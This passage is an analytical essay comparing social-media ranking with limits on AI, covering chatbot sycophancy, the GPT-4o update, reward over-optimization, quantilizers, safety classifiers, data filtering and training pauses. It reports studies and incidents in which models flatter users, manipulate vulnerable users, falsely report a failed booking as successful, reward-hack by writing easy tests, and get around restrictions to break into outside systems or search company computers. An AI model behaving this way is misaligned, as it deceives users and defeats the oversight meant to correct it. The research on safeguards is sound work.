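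The chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly". With too much weight on hearts, it also began ending answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to close a conversation, so saying goodbye was an easy way to get one. The reward model also tended to penalize proper refusals, because few people give them hearts.

Meta chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of messages given a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active that week. But only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a 28% increase adds 0.028 percentage points. Even if giving hearts caused users to stay active, this increase would raise the odds by only about 0.02%.

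An earlier system worked even more like a feed. In 2023 Chai Research, a chatbot company, had its model write several candidate replies and used a reward model to reject the low-scoring ones. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. The chatbot model was weak by current standards, so choosing among its replies may have helped more than it would with a newer model.

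Most chatbot training goes further than ranking because it changes what the model writes. After Facebook changed its ranking formula in 2018, publishers took months to learn what the new one rewarded. A chatbot adjusts during training, before any user sees the new version. A trial on a few users can therefore show how the chatbot's writing has changed, whereas a trial of a new feed can't show how publishers will change what they post.

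### Why approval rewards flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them without good reason. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy before the 2025 update. In a passage quoted by Fortune, the rules state that sycophancy "erodes trust" and that ChatGPT's job is to be useful to people, which doesn't mean praising them or always taking their side.

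Training a chatbot on user approval is closely parallel to ranking posts by engagement. People comment on posts that anger them and approve of answers that take their side, so both signals partly measure something other than value. Optimizing for either signal magnifies its errors, as Goodhart's law predicts.

How much harm training on user approval can cause depends on the users. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who would reward it for that. In a booking task, it learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what had happened.

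Even when only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. But the researchers had made these users easy to identify by giving them backgrounds that implied they were gullible or dependent. The experiment shows that training on user approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it didn't measure how often this happens with real people.

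Milder sycophancy is common in commercial models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users in early 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to it that combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

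An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose someone asks about a poor business idea. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

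Nothing seems to go wrong until the weight on approval passes 0.375, when training starts to favour flattery. If the weight starts at 0.1, two changes that each add 0.15 would look safe if engineers tested them separately, but together they would raise it to 0.4.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, though none measured sycophancy. The small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version, but some staff who tried it by hand thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to trust the trial, and later called this "the wrong call".

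For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, published in The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that the version, known internally as HH, stood out in the trial because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

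The public reacted very differently. Users complained immediately, including about a favourable answer one of them got about opening a "soggy cereal cafe". People in a trial mostly see their own conversations, whereas the public could compare screenshots, and praise is less convincing when everyone gets it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of user posts, describes people who found ChatGPT's feedback meaningless once they noticed it would endorse any position. Others valued the validation and said it had helped them.

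Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough if the employees' account is right, because HH also did better on daily return, which is much closer to retention than a thumbs-up.

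OpenAI then changed its launch rules:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unreliable personality, can now block a release even if user trials look good.
- Tests for sycophancy are part of the release process, and the judgment of hands-on testers counts for more.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

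On paper, the first rule lets a safety concern at OpenAI stop a change that users like, whereas at Facebook in 2020 a fall in the company's engagement measure could stop a safety change.

Withdrawing HH did not end the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version. They identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them ended up in hospital, and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer. The cases don't show how often such crises happen or how many would have occurred without the chatbot.

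### Changing how ChatGPT responds to distress

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more likely to challenge delusions. OpenAI said GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. An October update, made with help from more than 170 clinicians, went further. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three kinds of results, all based on whether responses met OpenAI's guidelines.

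| Type of conversation | Poor responses in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Poor responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test passed, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | −65% | −39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | −65% | −52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about −80% | −42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are probably the best evidence of improvement, and they show the smallest change. OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to measure its progress, so the model may have learned to meet the guidelines better than it learned the underlying skill. However, the clinicians were rating deliberately difficult conversations, and they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

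The comparisons also use different starting points. If August's GPT-5 was already 25% better than GPT-4o, a 39% improvement on GPT-4o implies a gain of about 19% since August (1 − 0.61/0.75). That is much less than the 65% measured in real use, though the two figures also come from different conversations. All these figures measure what the chatbot wrote, not whether fewer people came to harm.

In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But GPT-5 could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

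### What happened to use

Better responses to people in crisis should have little direct effect on total use, because such conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages and signs of strong emotional attachment in 0.03%. But about 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users show such attachment, which is about 1.2 million people.

One of OpenAI's tests supports this. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in which everyday responses users preferred after it added safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognize risks that only become clear over time. The test was internal and measured preferences rather than whether people came back.

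A general change of tone reaches far more conversations, and some users strongly disliked it. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, people campaigned on X under #Keep4o, VentureBeat reports. According to Platformer, OpenAI spent the following week reversing many of its decisions and restoring older models. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for another six months.

By January 2026, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). The company retired the model on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) calculates that 0.1% was about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The number could be several times higher, since ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

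The small share doesn't show that few people preferred the old style. GPT-4o was no longer the default, and the record of optional settings on social media suggests that few people would look for it. OpenAI had also made newer models warmer in response to the complaints and let users choose personalities such as "Friendly", so those models offered part of what GPT-4o's supporters wanted.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to The New York Times. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return, because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

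In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and paused side projects for eight weeks, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In early 2026, Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder.

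None of this evidence isolates the effect of making a model less agreeable. Google was improving its own chatbot at the same time, and Turley was trying to motivate people to meet a deadline. OpenAI could measure the effect by keeping a random group of users on a warmer or cooler version for a year, but it would be hard to justify giving anyone a version the company believes is dangerous.

### Satisfaction, dependence and returning

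Outside researchers can test the effects of agreeableness by giving the same model different instructions. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again. Because the other version was told to find fault with the user, these differences partly reflect the effect of being criticized.

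A longer experiment avoided this problem by including a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
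|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions (1 to 7) | 5.51 compared with 5.70 |
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot for advice | 0.37 points smaller |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Emotional well-being | No significant difference |

The fall in satisfaction is about 0.2 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of most changes to a feed. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute much of it to people feeling almost as understood by the chatbot as by the people around them. They chose dilemmas where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so ordinary use would probably have a weaker effect. The study also lasted only three weeks, which is too short to show whether people would eventually see less of their friends.

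In a separate test, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Letting users choose a personality may therefore satisfy them without reducing sycophancy, though it would let the large minority who prefer another style avoid the sycophantic one.

There is less evidence on whether agreeable chatbots keep users longer. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a trial of exercise coaching, reports dropout figures of 50% for an unempathetic chatbot, 33% for a standard one and 17% for an empathetic one. These add up to 100%, so they may be each group's share of a small number of dropouts rather than its dropout rate. Empathy also differs from sycophancy, since a coach can be kind about a missed run without saying it was a good idea to miss it.

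OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month in 2024, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That may be because lonely or unhappy people use it more. Safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea stalled for months, partly because some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. ChatGPT now shows these prompts.

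*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted statistically for dropouts, but without random assignment they can't rule out that declining well-being led people to rely on the characters.

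Sycophancy also persists in newer models. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a 2026 analysis by Anthropic of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### Restricting companion chatbots for minors

Companies have set stricter limits for teenagers than for adults. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for people under 18 by late November, after a transition that began with a limit of two hours a day. OpenAI planned a more restrictive model for teenagers and had introduced age prediction in most markets by January 2026. It also lets parents receive alerts if a child indicates plans for self-harm. It planned to loosen its limits for adults by allowing erotic conversations.

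A ban on open-ended chat is a much blunter limit than retraining a model. It removes flattery and dependence, but also any comfort or conversation practice a teenager was getting. Losing a companion can also be painful. When Replika, an earlier companion app, began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings.

Character.AI's age limit could provide better evidence than the surveys of its users. Researchers could compare the sleep, friendships and use of other chatbots of people just under and just over 18, who should be similar in most other ways. Teenagers who pass as adults or move to a service without an age limit would make the effect look smaller than it is.

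## What the platform record suggests about limits on AI capabilities

AI developers can limit a system by making it optimize less hard, by changing what they train it to do, or by blocking particular dangerous abilities and outputs. These roughly correspond to weakening a ranking algorithm, redirecting it, and demoting particular content on social media. On platforms, blunt limits generally reduce use more than targeted limits that achieve the same reduction in harm, and early measurements from AI models suggest a similar pattern. The platform record is much less informative about rare disasters, which are a major reason for limiting AI.

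| Limit on an AI system | Platform counterpart | Main way the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizing less hard | Weakening, such as a chronological or random feed | Platforms usually removed quality filters along with the optimizer, while an AI developer can keep its filters |
| Changing the training objective | Redirecting, such as Facebook's shift to comments and shares | A ranker computes its formula for every post, while a trained model only keeps habits that scored well in training |
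| Blocking dangerous abilities or outputs | Demotion of posts predicted to be harmful | Demotion succeeds if fewer people see a post, while a single answer about a weapon could do great harm |

### Over-optimizing a learned reward

The case for optimizing less hard starts with the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves people in practice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the start of over-optimization as the point where raising the predicted reward lowers the true one.

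That paper also summarizes the best-known experiment, by Gao and colleagues (2023). Human judgments are expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" model in place of people and trained other reward models to imitate its judgments. As they optimized a chatbot's answers against those imitations, the gold model's score for the answers rose at first and then fell.

One of the methods they tested works much like a feed. The chatbot writes *n* answers, and the system picks the one that the reward model scores highest. For this method, the gain in the true score roughly follows a simple curve:

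gain = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the chatbot would normally write, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The table uses invented values of 1 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*.

| Answers to choose from | Gain in true score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 0.76 |
| 25 million | 0 |

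Choosing from six answers gives about three-quarters of the maximum gain. Choosing from 20,000 instead of 150 gives a worse answer, although the predicted reward keeps rising. A limit near the point where quality peaks would therefore not make the answers worse. But the developer sees only the predicted reward and doesn't know where that point is. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve changes with the amount of training data.

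*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes, and it can appear before a model has gone through its training data once. The evidence for the general pattern is good, but the "true" reward in Gao's experiment was also a model's score, so a company can't use the experiment to predict when real users will start to object. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update shows that a company can pass that point without noticing.

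### Choosing at random from the best options

A quantilizer caps expected harm by optimizing less hard. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains it. The designer specifies a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, with a probability for each. The system ranks them by how well they seem to serve its goal, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities.

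If *q* is 0.1, the actions that remain make up 10% of ordinary behaviour, so each becomes at most ten times as likely as before. Even if all the harmful actions are in that top tenth, harm can rise only tenfold:

expected harm ≤ ordinary expected harm / *q*

If one ordinary action in 100,000 causes a disaster, the chance of disaster per action is at most one in 10,000 with *q* = 0.1 and at most one in 1,000 with *q* = 0.01.

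The next table shows how much performance a quantilizer gives up, assuming that the value of ordinary actions is normally distributed and the system ranks them correctly. The last row is for a system that draws 10,000 ordinary actions and takes the best one.

| Method | Average performance (SD above ordinary) | Greatest possible increase in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate ordinary actions (*q* = 1) | 0 | None |
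| *q* = 0.1 | 1.8 | 10 times |
| *q* = 0.01 | 2.7 | 100 times |
| Best of 10,000 | 3.9 | 10,000 times |

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 gives up more than half of the improvement from picking the best of 10,000 samples, and one with *q* = 0.01 gives up about 30%. The loss is much larger when success depends on an unusual idea. If people would think of the right experiment once in a million tries, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will choose it at most once in 10,000 tries.

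The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary actions are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random choice is very likely safe. But if 5% of the apples are rotten, the 1% ranked best could all be rotten, and the method guarantees nothing. The paper raises the question of where a trustworthy set of actions would come from. Human behaviour is an obvious candidate, but an action that is safe when one person takes it occasionally may not be safe when a million copies of an AI system take it every hour.

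Small risks also add up. If each action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a system that takes 1,000 independent actions has a roughly 10% chance of causing at least one. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers in three simple games where the reward differed from the real aim. In one, the player was supposed to drive a car to a finish line but was rewarded for being further to the right. A program trained to maximize the reward parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and it fell over instead of hopping.

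The quantilizers did better on the real aim than the maximizer in all three games. But only the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 in the robot game did much better than imitating human players, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" is therefore too strong. Carey also proves that a quantilizer offers the best guarantee only when the hidden part of the goal can contain unlimited losses but not unlimited gains.

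Google DeepMind doubts that developers will find it worthwhile to limit how hard a system optimizes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that doing so "would incur a significant performance cost" because it restricts all of the system's planning, including the harmless parts.

Chronological and random feeds had the same problem, since they were worse at finding both good posts and provocative ones. They are also much cruder than a quantilizer, which might pick at random from each user's best tenth of posts. Most platform trials went from full ranking to almost none, and none tested a feed like that. The large drops in use in those trials probably overstate how much use would fall if ranking were only mildly weakened. Facebook's chronological feed lost quality filters and showed a larger share of untrustworthy posts, which illustrates the need for a safe starting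 set.

### Changing what training rewards

A platform that sets the weight on comments to zero changes its feed immediately, because the ranking algorithm scores the next post with the new formula. But a chatbot doesn't calculate its training reward when it answers someone. Training has strengthened some habits and weakened others, and these changes can carry over to situations the reward never covered, so a developer who changes the reward has to train the model again and then test what it learned.

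OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes of this kind. The company is improving its reward models to detect more unsafe behaviour, training models to be more honest about their actions, and applying these methods at more stages of training. OpenAI doesn't say how much these changes reduce the models' other abilities.

Google DeepMind prefers to limit how far into the future the training reward extends. Suppose an AI agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If training rewards it for passing the tests, it can learn to write easy ones. The alternative is to reward each step only for its immediate results and for whether an overseer approves of it, so the agent gains nothing from making a later step easier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues (2025)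 in which this method prevented such multi-step cheating. But the agent would probably also miss good long-term plans whose value the overseer doesn't recognize.

Facebook's 2018 formula was meant to promote conversation but rewarded arguments, which shows that redirecting an algorithm can backfire. Researchers writing for Stanford HAI are more hopeful, and propose building societal values directly into the objectives of social media algorithms. They also ask whether similar methods could shape the values of AI systems more broadly. But a measure of democratic values would still be a proxy, so optimizing hard for it could also exploit its errors.

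### What safety classifiers cost

Anthropic has published some of the best figures on the side effects of a targeted AI limit. It uses classifiers to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

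*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that needs much less compute. A small detector uses signals that the model already produces while generating text, so it adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier for further checking, a staged design like that of Instagram's Explore page.

| Measure | Last-generation system | New system |
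|---|---|---|
| Computing cost, with last generation as 100 | 100 | 3.5 |
| Share of real queries refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Attempts by testers to defeat it | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk flaws found | 13 | 1 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight test questions | 4 | 0 |

If the last-generation system added the 23.7% reported in 2025, the new one adds only about 0.8%. The improvement in refusals is less clear. The paper emphasizes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, but its own measurement of the last-generation system is 0.073%, which makes the fall much smaller.

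The testers spent about 1,700 hours on the new system and found fewer flaws per attempt than before. This is encouraging but not conclusive. At the old rate, they would have found about 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts on average, and if flaws turn up independently, they would still have had a 12% chance of finding one or none. Against an intermediate version, experts outside the testing programme found attacks that worked on every question, though this took substantial effort.

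A refusal rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, and some of those refusals are correct. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would get one about every 100 days. But the refusals probably fall mostly on people who work in biology and chemistry. If these people sent 1% of queries and received every refusal, the system would refuse 5% of their queries. The figures also come from a month in which the classifiers ran in the background on real traffic, so they don't measure whether refusals make people use Claude less. Platforms have measured that kind of drop in use for many ranking changes.

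Success means something different for limits on AI capabilities than for demotion. A platform's classifier that catches 99% of hateful posts is excellent, because people see 99% fewer of them. But if a chatbot's classifier blocks 99% of attempts to get instructions for a weapon, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore count flaws and the hours needed to find them, rather than the average share of harmful answers.

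### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Classifiers protect only models that the developer runs itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can remove the classifier or train the model further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent such models from learning dangerous facts. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data without text related to biological threats.

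The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. A version that used a classifier to recheck suspicious documents removed only 4.96% in the final stage. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks, but much worse on the targeted biology. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training on the dangerous material. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words).

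That is still only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens in the original training, so a well-funded group could go further. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that a developer could restore the missing material fairly efficiently through further training, though an attacker would find it expensive. The developer could then offer the filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users.

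In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) go beyond filtering by alternating ordinary training with steps that make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. In a model with 1 billion parameters, restoring that knowledge took over 20 times as many tokens as it did with filtering alone. Stronger suppression did more damage to knowledge they wanted to keep, but this trade-off improved in larger models.

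These drawbacks are small, but the tests of "unrelated" abilities leave out legitimate work on vaccines and infectious disease, where a model trained without material about pathogens would be less useful. The tested models were also far smaller than the best current ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had tested how well filtering resists tampering in biological models, or how that resistance changes with model size.

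Filtering also does little against information a model receives after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous facts when someone supplied them, for example through a search tool. Removing knowledge from a chatbot therefore achieves less if the chatbot can browse the web.

### Pauses and offline training

OpenAI adopted much broader limits in 2026. In July, models in an internal security test got around their restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it said its largest planned training run was still on hold and that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

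On 20 September another model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these models now learn to search and browse on a stored copy of the web. The company also used hundreds of billions of tokens to have its own models attack the new barriers. The models found several flaws. OpenAI fixed them and expects future models to find more.

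OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents offline training as the responsible choice for now. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on it, explains that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it can't yet count on training alone to prevent harm. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. If the evidence of safety is insufficient, OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release.

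It is uncertain how much OpenAI lost because of the pauses and monitoring. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year. Smaller training runs continued during the first pause, so some work lost less time than that, while the largest run lost more. OpenAI gives no figure for lost revenue or for how much better its models would otherwise be. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models. On a fixed computing budget, that would leave about 17% less for the models themselves (1 − 1/1.2).

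Offline training is more like removing reshares from Facebook than like switching to a chronological feed. It keeps the training objective but closes one channel through which the system acts. Removing reshares also blocked reliable articles, and training on a stored copy of the web could similarly leave models worse at using live websites. No public test seems to have compared models trained on a stored copy with models trained on the live web.

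### Reasons to apply the platform record to AI

Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon made an early case for learning about AI from feeds. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, they argue that recommender systems and future general AI share technical problems, and that work on recommenders gives researchers faster feedback because so many people already use them. In a 2021 update, they conceded that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", but said their main argument didn't depend on it.

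The evidence is now much better, and it favours targeted limits. Showing random posts on TipTop cut time spent by 35% and toxicity by 27%, while hiding toxic posts on Facebook cut use by 9% and toxicity by 73%. For each percentage point of toxicity removed, the random posts reduced use about ten times as much. The platforms and measures differ, so this ratio is rough, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap. The AI figures fit the same pattern, since a classifier refuses one query in 2,000 while a pause stops whole training runs.

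However, developers can target a limit only at a harm they already know about. A classifier for questions about biological weapons would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI used pauses and isolation partly because its models had failed in ways it hadn't anticipated. The platform comparison supports targeted limits where developers can describe and detect the harm, but it doesn't show that targeted limits can replace broader ones.

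Early estimates of a limit's drawbacks can also be wrong for both platforms and AI systems. Some quality changes reduced use at first and increased it later, though most ranking changes didn't follow this pattern. The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell because engineers found a more efficient design within a year, and OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead may fall for the same reason. A government that judged a safety rule by the first working version would probably overestimate its long-term burden.

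Platforms and AI companies also both face competitive pressure. Meta made part of its settlement over teenagers conditional on rivals accepting the same limits, and OpenAI set a target for daily users soon after making ChatGPT more cautious. Gürsun's *Three Lessons from the Social Media Era for the Age of AI* treats the incentives of social media as a warning for AI. A company that spends a fifth more on monitoring has reason to worry about competitors with lower monitoring costs.

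Competition may not explain as much of the platforms' behaviour as this suggests. ProMarket (2025) argues that social media companies face little threat from new entrants, and that their existing rivals also depend on advertising and have the same incentives. A platform might therefore reject a costly safety change even without a close competitor. AI companies may face stronger competition, since people can switch chatbots without leaving their friends behind. But they sometimes restrict their own systems without waiting for rivals. Constantin reports that Anthropic cut live internet access from its internal evaluations on 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI announced its own change for training.

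### Planning and rare disasters

The platform record is weakest as evidence about AI systems that plan. A typical ranker chooses from posts that already exist. If the platform removes the top post, the ranker shows the next one and doesn't try to recover the first. An AI agent can look for another way to get what was removed. In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running model that found something it had been using was missing and began searching other computers on the company's network without a good reason. OpenAI rated the incident low severity, but a capable agent may get around a small limit that would hold for a feed ranker.

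Platforms have some experience of this problem because people adapted to their ranking algorithms, even though the algorithms themselves didn't plan. Publishers learned what Facebook rewarded, and recommendations of conspiracy videos on YouTube partly recovered after the company demoted the videos. Those responses took weeks or months, which gave the companies time to notice. The 35-second stop at OpenAI reflects an expectation that an AI agent could do damage much faster. Agents can also work in large groups, and OpenAI's November document mentions a research project that used 10,000 of them on a single mathematical problem.

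A more basic difficulty is that most harms from feeds happen often enough to measure. The TipTop experiment recorded millions of views of toxic posts in one month, enough to detect a change of a few percent with a holdout.

The chance of a rare disaster is hard to estimate from a track record because there are few or no cases to count. If a system runs for a total of *n* years without a disaster, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the chance is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 disaster-free years. The developer could run thousands of copies at once, but copies of the same model may all fail for the same reason, so they don't count as independent tests. The next model might also behave differently.

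A holdout also needs a comparison group that the change doesn't affect. TipTop could give random posts to some users and leave everyone else's feed unchanged. But if an AI system without a safety limit caused a pandemic, people using the limited version would catch the disease too. Deliberately running the riskier version to measure the difference would also be unacceptable.

These problems affect the benefit side of a decision much more than the cost side. Suppose a limit costs 1% of the yearly value of AI, and a disaster would cost 1,000 times that yearly value. The limit is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by more than one in 100,000. If it lowers the chance by only one in a million, it costs ten times what it saves. People can use platform experiments to help estimate the 1%, but not to determine which of the two probabilities is right.

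The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases to deal with rare accidents. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as in those industries will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

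Developers can still measure lesser failures that might lead to a disaster. Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. Such replays let developers safely compare a system with and without a limit, as holdouts do for platforms, but they only cover failures that someone has already seen.
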